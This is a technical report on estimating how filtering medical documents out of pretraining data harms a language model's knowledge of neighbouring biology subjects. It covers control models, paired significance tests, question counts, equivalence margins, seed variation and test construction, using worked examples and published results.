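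Several studies have compared accuracy with the number of relevant training documents. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the documents relevant to trivia questions and found that several families of models answered much more accurately when there were many such documents. For GPT-3, whose training data is not public, the counts came from a similar public collection. *FActScore* (2023) checked individual claims in texts that models wrote about people, and compared accuracy with how often each person appeared in pretraining text. Even for PerplexityAI, which can search the web, accuracy fell by 50% in relative terms for people mentioned less often.

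These studies show a correlation, and well-known facts may be easier for other reasons. Changing the training data is a stronger test. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports training experiments in which adding pages selected for answering factual test questions raised factual scores.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started instead with facts that a model had learned, such as the capital of France, and found the training documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris". They edited those documents so the two names no longer appeared together, then repeated that stretch of training from a saved copy of the model. They concluded that the matching documents did not fully explain what the model knew. It may have learned from text their search missed, so a developer who counts relevant documents can also expect to overestimate some losses.

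Counting can also underestimate the losses, because a blocklist doesn't remove documents at random. Almost any page that explains complement activation will use the term, so the filter may remove nearly everything on that reaction while keeping half the text on immunity. If it removed half of a subject's documents at random, a fact stated in three of them would have only a one-in-eight chance of disappearing entirely.

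Skills are harder to predict than facts, because text can teach a skill without being about it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) ranked five million training documents by their estimated influence on a model's answers. For factual questions, 73 documents contained the full answer, and 35 of these were among the most influential 0.02%. For reasoning questions, 43 documents contained the answer to a step, but only 9 ranked that high. Most of what helped the model reason must have come from other documents, perhaps worked examples of similar problems. Reports of drug trials could likewise help a model understand why a fertiliser experiment needs an untreated plot, though no subject label would connect the two.

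### A worked prediction for the medicine filter

Suppose a developer applies the medicine filter to 100 million documents and removes 1 million. It then samples one in every thousand documents from both the removed and the kept text. As in the earlier precision example, 700 of the 1,000 documents sampled from the removed text are medical, as are 175 of the 99,000 sampled from the kept text.

To turn shares into predictions, the developer can assume that accuracy rises by a fixed number of points, b, each time the number of relevant documents doubles. Then

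predicted fall = b × log₂(1 / (1 − share removed)).

The developer can estimate b from an existing model trained on similar text by counting the relevant documents for a few hundred questions and measuring how accuracy changes with the count. The table uses invented sample counts and b = 5.

| Subject | Sampled documents removed / kept | Share removed | Predicted fall (points) | Test to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
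| Human physiology in school biology | 120 / 30 | 80% | 11.6 | How the kidneys clean blood and the heart pumps it |
| Hormones and cell signalling | 60 / 40 | 60% | 6.6 | How insulin gets sugar into cells |
| Epidemiology | 50 / 50 | 50% | 5.0 | Reading disease rates and comparing groups |
| Pregnancy and early development | 45 / 105 | 30% | 2.6 | How an embryo gets oxygen and food |
| Inheritance | 50 / 150 | 25% | 2.1 | How traits pass from parents to children |
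| Microbes in soil and food | 30 / 170 | 15% | 1.2 | How yeast makes bread rise |
| Photosynthesis and ecology | 5 / 495 | 1% | 0.1 | Food chains, and what plants take from the air |
| Everything outside biology and medicine | 60 / 97,815 | 0.06% | 0.0 | Law, history and computing questions |

Physiology comes first, although the filter was right to remove its 120 documents under Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine. Under the same definition, it should have kept the documents on epidemiology and pregnancy.

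The order of the rows is more reliable than the predicted falls. Even the share for cell signalling, estimated from 100 sampled documents, could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, and b is at best approximate. The developer should also move a subject up the list if its facts appear in few documents. A model trained without a quarter of the text on inheritance may still answer questions on how traits pass from parents to children but fail questions on the coat colours of one breed of rabbit, so the test needs both kinds of question.

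Harm recognition has no row because it isn't a subject. To predict its loss, the developer can mark the medical documents in both samples that warn readers against a dangerous practice, such as stopping insulin. If 80 removed documents and 20 kept ones contain such warnings, the filter has removed 80% of the medical warnings, and a test of recognizing dangerous advice belongs near the top of the list.

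## Control models, question counts and statistical tests

Based on the sampled text, the predicted falls were 6.6 points on hormones and cell signalling and 2.1 points on inheritance. To test these predictions, the developer needs control models to check whether the filter caused any fall, and enough questions to distinguish falls of these sizes from chance.

### Control models

| Model | How the developer trains it | Explanation it rules out |
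|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same architecture, settings and number of tokens as the filtered model, on the full corpus | The filtered model was smaller or trained for less time |
| Random-removal model | Same amount of text removed, chosen at random | Any removal of that size would have done the same |
| Replacement model | Full corpus plus the replacement text given to the filtered model, with the same total tokens | Gains from the replacement text hid a loss |
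| Repeated runs | Baseline and filtered model again, with different random seeds | One run happened to turn out well or badly |

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the text.

A filtered model trained on the usual number of tokens trains on some of the remaining text twice, and the random-removal model measures how much that repetition lowers scores. Suppose the baseline gets 50% of cell biology questions right, the random-removal model 49% and the filtered model 44%. One point of the fall comes from having less varied text, and the other five come from losing these particular documents. The developer should remove the same number of tokens at random as the filter removed, and from the same sources. Otherwise the random-removal model loses mostly web pages while the filtered model loses mostly papers, and the comparison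 can't separate the effect of the text's subject from the effect of its type.

Two further checks need no extra models. Comparing two baselines with different seeds should show no consistent fall, and if a test often finds a "loss" between them, its error bars are too narrow. Medical questions should show a large fall. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes similar checks in an earlier study by Kaplan, who compared two samples from one model and included cases with a known effect.

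### Equal tokens, equal computing or equal general loss

Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so two models of the same design trained on the same number of tokens usually use the same compute. Loss masking is an exception because masked tokens take as much compute to process as any others. A model trained with loss masking therefore learns from fewer tokens than the baseline when both use the same compute.

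Keeping training compute equal can also change the mix of training text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with removable parts for specialist subjects. When they showed a model specialist text more often, they cut the general text to keep compute the same.

The developer could instead train the filtered model until its loss on general text matches the baseline's, and then compare the two models on biology. This separates damage to biology from a slight overall weakness, but it hides the overall weakness, so the developer has to report the extra training. For most purposes, the better main comparison is between models trained on the same number of tokens, because it shows how much performance the filter removes for a fixed amount of training.

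Roland and colleagues convert a difference in loss into training cost:

compute ratio = computing the baseline needed to reach the other model's loss / baseline's total computing.

In a small experiment on children's stories, the filtered models did as well on general stories as a baseline 96% of the way through training, a ratio of 0.96. On one removed topic, the ratio was 0.65. Rathi and Radford made a similar calculation for their largest models and found that document filtering reduced medical ability to that of a baseline trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. The same calculation on biology text would express collateral loss as wasted training. However, a model's loss falls slowly late in training, so a tiny difference in loss can produce an alarming ratio, and readers need both the ratio and the difference in loss.

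### Comparing answers question by question

Both models should answer the same questions, and the developer should keep each answer as well as the totals. Here is an invented result on 1,000 biology questions.

| | Filtered model right | Filtered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 320 | 180 |
| Baseline wrong | 120 | 380 |

The baseline scores 50% and the filtered model 44%. Only the 300 questions that exactly one model got right tell the two apart. Call their share q, here 0.30, and the fall in accuracy d, here (180 − 120) / 1,000 = 0.06. The standard error, which measures how far the result would typically vary with another set of similar questions, is

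standard error = √((q − d²) / n),

where n is the number of questions. This gives 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall, from 2.6 to 9.4 points.

McNemar's test uses the same 300 questions. If the models were equally good, each would do better on about half of them, like heads and tails in 300 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 180 to 120 would then happen less than one time in a thousand, so this fall is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions the developer picked.

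Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points, because it ignores that many questions are easy for both models. Miller (2024) recommends the paired method for this reason in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, the unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

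### How many questions to ask

Before writing the test, the developer can work out how many questions it needs. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if the observed fall exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of this happening (80% power), the true fall must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives the 7.84 in the formula:

n ≈ 7.84 × (q − d²) / d².

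| Fall to detect | q = 0.15 | q = 0.30 | q = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,600 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 | 1,400 |
| 10 points | 110 | 230 | 340 |

The developer won't know q until both models exist, but can estimate it from two similar models. A value of 0.30 is reasonable for models of the strength O'Brien and colleagues trained. A model that scores 45% on four-option questions might know 27% of the answers and guess the rest. If two such models knew the same answers but guessed independently, exactly one of them would be right on 27% of the questions. Copies of one model disagree less. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a median q of 0.14 on MMLU between models and compressed copies that store each parameter less precisely.

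With q at 0.30, reliably detecting a 10-point fall takes 230 questions, and MMLU has only about 170 on virology. Its 454 high-school and college biology questions are enough to detect a fall of about 7 points. The full MMLU can detect a fall of 1.3 points, but most of its questions are on other subjects.

The predictions for the medicine filter need very different numbers of questions to test. The 11.6-point fall in physiology would need about 170, the fall in cell signalling 530, and the fall in inheritance 5,300. The 1.2-point fall on microbes in soil and food would need over 16,000, so the developer would do better to measure loss on articles about microbes.

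Scoring the probability a model gives the correct answer, instead of marking its answer right or wrong, can also reduce the number of questions needed. In one of Miller's examples, with true-or-false questions of evenly spread difficulty, marking only the most probable answer triples the variance of a single model's score compared with scoring probabilities. But probabilities measure confidence as well as knowledge, so the developer should choose the scoring method before seeing results.

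### The baseline has to know the subject

Adding more questions doesn't help if the baseline has little knowledge to lose. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller baselines were too weak on exam questions to show whether filtering had any effect, so they relied on loss instead for those models. Even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so they switched to a more educational collection.

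If a model guesses blindly on the four-option questions it can't answer, losing a third of its knowledge removes a third of its margin over 25%. The baseline must score about 46% for that loss to produce a 7-point fall, which is detectable with 454 questions. If the baseline scores 30%, even a complete loss of knowledge lowers the score by only 5 points, and detecting that fall takes 930 questions.

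A very strong baseline causes a different problem if the questions are easy, because the filtered model may lack the baseline's weaker knowledge of cell signalling and still answer every question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, warns that tests that are too easy or too hard aren't useful for comparing models. Piloting questions of varying difficulty on the baseline will show which ones leave room for scores to fall.

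### Showing that a difference is small

A finding of "no significant drop" often means only that the test had too few questions. Suppose that, on a 170-question virology test, the baseline model correctly answers 32 questions that the filtered model misses, and the filtered model correctly answers 20 that the baseline misses. The filtered model's score is then 7.1 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.2 points to a fall of 15.3. The fall isn't significant, but the interval includes a large loss, so the developer can hardly claim that the filtered model kept its virology knowledge.

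To show that a difference is small, the developer fixes a margin before the test, such as 3 points. An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 3 points or more and one to rule out a gain of 3 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within 3 points. In practice, the developer checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.

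On a test of 3,000 questions with q = 0.30, the standard error is 1 point. Here are three possible results.

| Observed fall | 95% interval for the fall | 90% interval for the fall | Verdict with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 4.4 to 7.6 | The filtered model is worse, by more than the margin |
| 1.8 | −0.2 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 3.4 | No significant drop, but not shown to be within 3 points |
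| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | Shown to be within 3 points |

With enough questions, a fall in score can be statistically significant and still within the margin. With 12,000 questions, an observed fall of 1.5 points would have a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.5. This interval excludes zero, so the fall is significant, but it is smaller than the fall the developer set out to rule out. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a similar result for models solving puzzles in English and Korean. Four of 12 models did detectably better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the 10-point margin.

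Small margins require very large tests. If the models are truly equal, the number of questions for an 80% chance of passing both one-sided tests is

n ≈ 8.56 × q / margin².

With q = 0.30, a 3-point margin requires about 2,900 questions and a 1-point margin requires 25,700, nearly twice as many as MMLU has. Singh publishes lower counts for MMLU with q = 0.14, giving 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin. His formula uses a multiplier of 6.18, which gives an 80% chance of passing each one-sided test but only a 60% chance of passing both. An 80% chance of passing both would require about 3,000 questions for the 2-point margin and 12,000 for the 1-point margin.

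The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of models by loss. All ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03, but only five were with a margin of 0.02. A developer who sets the margin after seeing the results can therefore choose one that gives the verdict they want. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a practical requirement or a known noise level instead of a round number. It also describes a one-sided version, called non-inferiority, which suits a developer who doesn't mind if biology performance improves. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used a margin of 0.02 in loss.

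Few developers set a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that compressed models were as good as the originals, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance or with the answers needed to check the claim.

Models with equivalent average scores may still know different things. Singh found identical scores in 145 of 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models, but in 128 of those 145 the models had answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, on one MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The developer should therefore report q alongside the fall in score.

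The scoring procedure can matter as much as the sample. O'Brien and colleagues reported two MMLU results for the weak filter, falls of 0.10 and 0.96 points, which would lead to different verdicts against a 1-point margin. If q was 0.30, the 90% interval for the smaller fall runs from a gain of 0.7 points to a fall of 0.9, which would pass. The interval for the larger fall runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a fall of 1.7, which would fail. Singh saw a much larger effect on a mathematics test, where changing the rule for finding the answer in a model's output raised the model's score from 23% to 57%.

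### Related questions and many subjects

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. But test writers often write several questions on one passage, or reword one question several times, and a model that doesn't know the underlying fact will probably miss them all. If a model always gets all five versions of a question right or all five wrong, a test with 500 questions on 100 facts contains only 100 independent results.

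Clustered standard errors account for related answers. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, and the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On a mathematics test that asked the same questions in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. A simple way to make the same correction is to resample the results many times, drawing whole groups of related questions, and measure how much the fall in score varies. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this and for the paired tests.

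Testing many subjects creates false alarms. At the 5% level, 57 subjects with no real change would produce about three significant results on average. Two standard corrections deal with this:

- Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. The developer sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing changed) from smallest to largest. With m subjects, the smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails.
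- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the subjects it flags. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then flags the k subjects with the smallest p-values.

Suppose eight biology subjects have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.040, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Five are below 0.05, but only two remain significant under Holm's method and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. A developer looking for damage should usually prefer Benjamini–Hochberg, since a false alarm leads only to a closer look at one subject.

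Corrections also make real losses easier to miss. A developer who tests 57 subjects, applies Holm's method and reports "no significant drop" has required very strong evidence before counting any drop as significant. It is better to choose a few subjects beforehand, based on the sample of removed text, and test those with enough questions. The developer can claim that every chosen subject is within the margin only if each one passes its own equivalence test.

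### Current guidance on error bars

Official guidance recommends error bars but leaves much of the method to the evaluator. NIST, the US standards institute, announced draft practices in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*) and took comments until the end of March. The draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade publication Executive Gov. The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, recommends a power analysis to check that a test has enough questions, but doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

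NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a further report, which distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak. For collateral loss, accuracy on similar questions usually matters more, because biology students won't ask the exact questions in the test. The examples above use the wider intervals that apply to all similar questions.

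According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Messing (2026) found that the standard errors reported in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Variation between training runs

None of these intervals fully covers differences between training runs. They allow for answers that flip at random from one question to the next, but not for a run that happens to turn out better or worse at a whole subject. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports a statistically significant difference in loss between two runs of one design that differed only in their seeds. The difference was 0.013, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.021.

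The size of this variation depends on the model and the test:

- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained one 1.6-billion-parameter model to the 90% mark, then finished it three times on different text. MMLU came out at 36.1%, 36.2% and 36.3%, but a test of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. Runs with different seeds from the start could vary more.
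- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that accuracy varied greatly, even when the order of the text stayed the same. HellaSwag was relatively stable.
- van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten runs at each of five smaller sizes. Training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between runs was about twice the question-sampling error on a 1,000-question test. That study varied the seed in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, so the ratio may not hold for pretraining.

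If a model's ability in biology varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one baseline and one filtered model has a standard error of at least 1.4 points (√2), however many questions the test has. A 2-point fall could easily come from differences in random seed. Three runs of each model would reduce the error from seeds to 0.8 points.

Giving each baseline and its filtered partner the same seed may help further. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with three seeds to test a different change to training. The baseline's average score varied by 0.5 points across seeds, but the gain over the baseline varied by only 0.2. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have given the wrong sign. Filtering changes the order of the text, so the two runs will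 never match exactly, even with the same seed.

### When there is only one pair of models

Most developers can't afford to repeat a large pretraining run. With one baseline and one filtered model, a paired test can show that these two models differ, but not that the filter caused the difference.

The developer can still judge whether the seed is a likely explanation, for example by training several small pairs and comparing their loss on biology text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 0.008 in loss across seeds for a 300-million-parameter model. With that much variation, the two models in a single pair would need to differ by more than about 0.02 before the seed became an unlikely cause. Larger models trained on more text may vary by a different amount.

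As another check, the developer can divide MMLU's questions on unrelated subjects, such as law and history, into groups of about 450, the size of the biology test, and measure the change in each. If biology fell by 9 points and no other group moved by more than 5, an unlucky run is a less likely explanation, though still possible because a seed could affect biology more than other subjects.

The paired result may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the filtered model, because a model that is 9 points worse at biology will give its users worse answers whether the filter or the seed caused the drop.

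## Testing knowledge next to the filtered topic

After settling the controls and question counts, the developer can build the test, a set of questions on benign subjects close to medicine. Ready-made tests rarely fit. MMLU's biology questions, for example, cover both photosynthesis and the human body.

To build a test around the filter, the developer writes down where medicine ends, chooses neighbouring subjects and collects questions about them. The developer then removes any questions that require medical knowledge and checks that the baseline model can answer the rest.

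### Writing down the boundary

The test should use the same definition of medicine as the filter. Otherwise, some knowledge the filter was meant to remove will be counted as collateral loss. Under the definition Rathi and Radford used, for example, a question on how the kidneys clean the blood measures an intended loss. A developer who regrets that loss can still include the question, but should report the result separately from results on subjects outside the definition.

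A list of subjects always leaves some cases unclear. Rathi and Radford's definition removes treatments but keeps pregnancy and childcare, so it doesn't make clear whether to remove a page that advises women to take folic acid before pregnancy. The developer can add a ruling and an example to the definition each time such a case comes up. Two people can find these cases early by separately sorting the same 100 draft questions and comparing the results.

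Giving the neighbouring subjects their own labels also helps. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medicine under nearly the same definition. They had a language model label each document as medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology or other, rather than just medical or not. They instructed the model to judge a document by its subject, not its vocabulary, so an article on hormones in fish shouldn't count as medical just because it mentions insulin. On 300 documents they had labelled by hand, the model reached an F1 of 0.89. The same five labels would work for test questions.

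### Choosing subjects and collecting questions

The predictions from the sampled text show which subjects to test. In the worked example, among the subjects that the definition keeps, accuracy is predicted to fall most on hormones and cell signalling and on epidemiology. Testing these takes about 530 and 930 questions respectively. For inheritance and microbes, measuring the model's loss on articles is more practical than using questions. Photosynthesis and ecology make a good comparison because the filter should barely affect them. If accuracy on photosynthesis falls as far as accuracy on cell signalling, missing text on hormones is probably not the cause.

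Published exams are the easiest source of questions, but the training text may contain those questions and their answers. If the filter removes a page of exam answers, the filtered model can't memorize them, and the test exaggerates how much knowledge of the subject it lost. The developer can reduce this risk by rewording the questions or by writing new ones that cover the topics in a textbook's table of contents. Writing questions from the removed documents would also exaggerate the loss, because they would test the particular facts those documents happened to contain.

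Each question should test one fact or one step of reasoning, and each subject needs both well-known and obscure facts.

### Removing questions that need medicine

A question that looks like biology can depend on knowledge of medicine. At least two people who know both subjects should read every question and mark any that a student couldn't answer from a biology textbook with no medicine in it. The table gives some examples.

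| Subject | Question to keep | Question to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones and cell signalling | Which hormone makes muscle cells take in more sugar? | Which hormone do people with type 1 diabetes inject? |
| Epidemiology | Town A has more colds than town B. Why might its rate still be lower? | Which symptoms separate flu from a cold? |
| Inheritance | Two brown rabbits have a white offspring. What does this suggest about white fur? | Which inherited diseases do hospitals test newborns for? |
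| Microbes in soil and food | Why does yeast make bread dough rise? | Which infections does penicillin treat? |

The answer to both hormone questions is insulin. Training could teach a model what insulin does in a cell without teaching it that people inject insulin, so only the question about insulin's role in the cell belongs in a biology test.

Even a few medical questions in a biology test can produce a false finding of collateral loss. Suppose 10% of the questions require medical knowledge, and the filtered model scores 25 points lower on them, as the developer intended. The biology score then falls by 2.5 points even if the model has lost no biology knowledge.

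Reviewers should also check the wrong options. If the three wrong options are drug names, the baseline model can use what it learned about the drugs' effects to rule them out, but the filtered model can't.

The general tests need the same care. Glarou and Jaggi left MMLU's questions on nutrition, human ageing and human sexuality out of all their scores because these subjects concern health. Before measuring loss on articles, Rathi and Radford used a language model to take non-medical documents out of the medical set and medical documents out of the others, then removed unrelated tokens from what was left.

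### Checking the baseline

Next, the developer runs the baseline on the questions. If the baseline scores too close to chance, the developer should add easier questions rather than drop the ones it got wrong.

Dropping those questions would create a false loss. Suppose two models know the same 27% of the answers on a four-option test and guess blindly on the rest, so each scores about 45%. If the developer keeps only the questions that the baseline got right, the baseline scores 100% on them and the other model about 70%, because it gets only about a quarter of the baseline's lucky guesses right. A developer who wants to select questions by difficulty should use a third model of similar strength.

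### Shortcuts and wrong answer keys

The questions that survive can still measure the wrong thing if a model can work out the answer from the options alone. A quick check is to score a rule that always picks the longest option. It should get about 25%, but on WMDP-Bio it gets 46%. Exam writers tend to qualify the correct answer to make it strictly true, which makes it longer. The developer can fix this by lengthening the wrong options.

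A more thorough check is to show several models the options without the question. O'Brien and colleagues made a "robust" version of WMDP-Bio by dropping questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. If the models guessed blindly and independently, all three would be right on only 1.6% of the questions (0.25³), so the check would rarely discard a good question by accident. The models used for this check should not be the ones under comparison, for the same reason that the baseline shouldn't choose its own questions.

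A developer writing new questions can phrase them all to work both with lettered options and in cloze form. "Which of these is not a mammal?" works only with options, while "What do bees collect from flowers to make honey?" works both ways. Comparing the filtered model's scores in the two formats then helps show whether it is using the options to make up for lost knowledge.

Wrong answer keys also hide losses. When the key is wrong, a model that knows the true answer always loses the mark, while a model that guesses blindly among four options gets it a quarter of the time. Losing knowledge therefore raises the score on those questions. If a share e of the keys is wrong,

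measured fall = (0.75 − e) × knowledge lost.

If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a 20-point loss of knowledge lowers the score by 13 points instead of 15. If a quarter are wrong, the score falls by only 10. Such errors would be especially harmful in MMLU's virology test, which has too few questions to reliably detect a fall of less than about 12 points. With a quarter of its keys wrong, the test could easily miss a 20-point loss of knowledge.

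In a small test, an expert should check the answer key for every question. In a large one, the developer can have several strong models answer the questions and send the expert those where the models give the same answer but it differs from the key.

### Accuracy near the boundary

Rathi and Radford ran the most direct published test of whether filtering can remove a model's medical knowledge but keep its knowledge of biology. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web text. At each size, they trained an unfiltered baseline, a model on data with medical documents filtered out, and two models with medical tokens filtered out, one by loss masking and one by removal.

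Filtering by document removes a lot of harmless text. The paper's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter either discards useful text or leaves some medical text in.

They tested the largest models in four subject areas:

- Medicine: questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, plus six MMLU subjects, including anatomy and virology.
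- Biology: MMLU's biology questions.
- Other science: MMLU's science and mathematics questions outside biology and medicine.
- Non-science: MMLU subjects such as law and history.

Before the test, they trained each model on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions to teach it the format. This raised accuracy on similar unseen questions from 23% to 66%.

The filtered models scored around chance on both medical exams. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the US exam and on MMLU's medical subjects. The two methods did about equally well on everything the filter was meant to spare.

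In the main text, Rathi and Radford report "no noticeable degradation" on any of the subjects they wanted to keep. But in the caption to the results chart, they write that token filtering slightly reduces performance on biology, the subject nearest the boundary, and has no effect on other science or non-science subjects. They give the scores only in the chart and report no statistical test.

Both descriptions could be fair. MMLU has too few biology questions to reliably detect a fall of less than about 7 points, so biology could have fallen by several points unnoticed. A medicine filter that removes slightly too much should also produce the pattern in the caption. But the other two areas have far more questions, so an equally small fall there would have been easier to see, and its absence makes general damage less likely.

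The extra training on multiple-choice questions may also have narrowed the gap. More than 8,000 of the questions came from school science tests, so both models could have picked up some basic biology from them. Rathi and Radford avoided this problem in a second test by scoring the base models in cloze form, without the extra training. The filtered models again scored around chance on medicine and generally matched the baseline elsewhere.

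They also measured loss on articles. On medical articles, the largest model trained with token removal only matched a baseline trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. In 521-million-parameter models, token filters harmed performance on biology less than document filters did for the same harm to performance on medicine.

### Task loss

Glarou and Jaggi used a finer measure than accuracy, called task loss, which is the loss on the correct answer to a question. If the correct answer has m tokens,

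task loss = −(1/m) × Σ log p(answer token | question and earlier answer tokens),

averaged over all the questions. The prompt contains only the question, as in cloze scoring, but the wrong answers play no part. A higher task loss means that the model finds the correct answers less likely.

Task loss is useful for small models because it can change while accuracy stays near chance. Suppose a baseline model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong answer 0.15, and a filtered model gives the right answer only 0.02 and the same wrong answer 0.15. Both models get the question wrong, so accuracy doesn't change, but task loss rises by 1.6 if the answer is a single token.

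Task loss also has a weakness. It rises when a model forgets a fact, but also when the answer's wording is just less familiar to it. Here is an invented example for the question "Which part of a cell releases energy from sugar?"

| Model | Loss on "mitochondria" | Loss on the best wrong answer | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Filtered model A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
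| Filtered model B | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

All three models get the question right. Task loss is 1.0 higher for both filtered models, but only model A has become less able to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Model B has become less likely to produce any technical word for a part of a cell. This makes it less useful to a student, who would want it to use the right terms, but it hasn't lost this fact. Developers should report the lead alongside task loss so that readers can tell these two effects apart.

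### Biology task loss at four model sizes

Glarou and Jaggi mainly study a way to make removed knowledge harder to restore, but they also compare ordinary filtering with a baseline. They trained models of 113 million to 1,030 million parameters on the same kind of educational web text that Rathi and Radford used. Their document filter removed documents, starting with the most medical, until it had taken out 20% of all tokens. It caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical.

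Their token filter used removal, not loss masking, and took out 15% of tokens for the three smaller models and 20% for the largest.

The table shows the change from the baseline. General text loss is the loss on web documents that the document filter would keep. General task loss covers MMLU questions outside biology, medicine and health, and biology task loss covers MMLU's 454 biology questions. Medical task loss is the average across MMLU's medical subjects, the two medical exams and a set of 16,407 consumer health questions.

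| Parameters | Filter | General text loss | General task loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Document | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million | Token | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
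| 521 million | Token | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
| 1,030 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1,030 million | Token | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

Results for the largest document-filtered model show that a general measure can miss lost knowledge. The model's general text loss improved slightly, falling by 0.02, which makes sense because it used its whole training budget on documents that the filter keeps, while the baseline used only 80% of its budget on them. General task loss barely changed. But biology task loss rose by 0.44, about a third of the rise in medical task loss.

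The 0.44 rise in loss on biology answers means that the filtered model typically gave each token of a correct answer about 36% less probability than the baseline did, since e^(−0.44) is about 0.64. The reduction was about 72% for medical answers and 3% for general ones. With token filtering, it was about 64% for biology and 95% for medicine.

Even an overall task loss would have hidden most of this increase. Pooled with the 11,817 general questions, the biology questions would make up 3.7% of the total, so a rise of 0.44 in their loss would raise the average by only 0.016.

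Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so an unlucky run could explain any single row of the table. Bad luck is much less likely to explain the whole table, because document filtering raised biology task loss by 0.39 to 0.46 more than general task loss at all four model sizes. They also averaged task loss over four saved copies of each model from the last tenth of training, which smooths out short-term fluctuations.

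It is less clear how much of the rise is collateral loss. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medicine includes human anatomy and physiology, and high-school biology courses teach some of both, so some of the 454 questions probably test knowledge that the filter was meant to remove. They also don't report how the probabilities of wrong answers changed, so the model may have lost familiarity with biological terms more than it lost facts. Sorting the questions by the written definition and computing each right answer's lead over the wrong answers would address both doubts without any new training.

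These results are consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that biology accuracy fell little or not at all. Task loss can rise a lot before the model's top answer changes. Glarou and Jaggi also set their document filter to catch nearly all medical text, which greatly lowered its precision, while Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance recall and precision.

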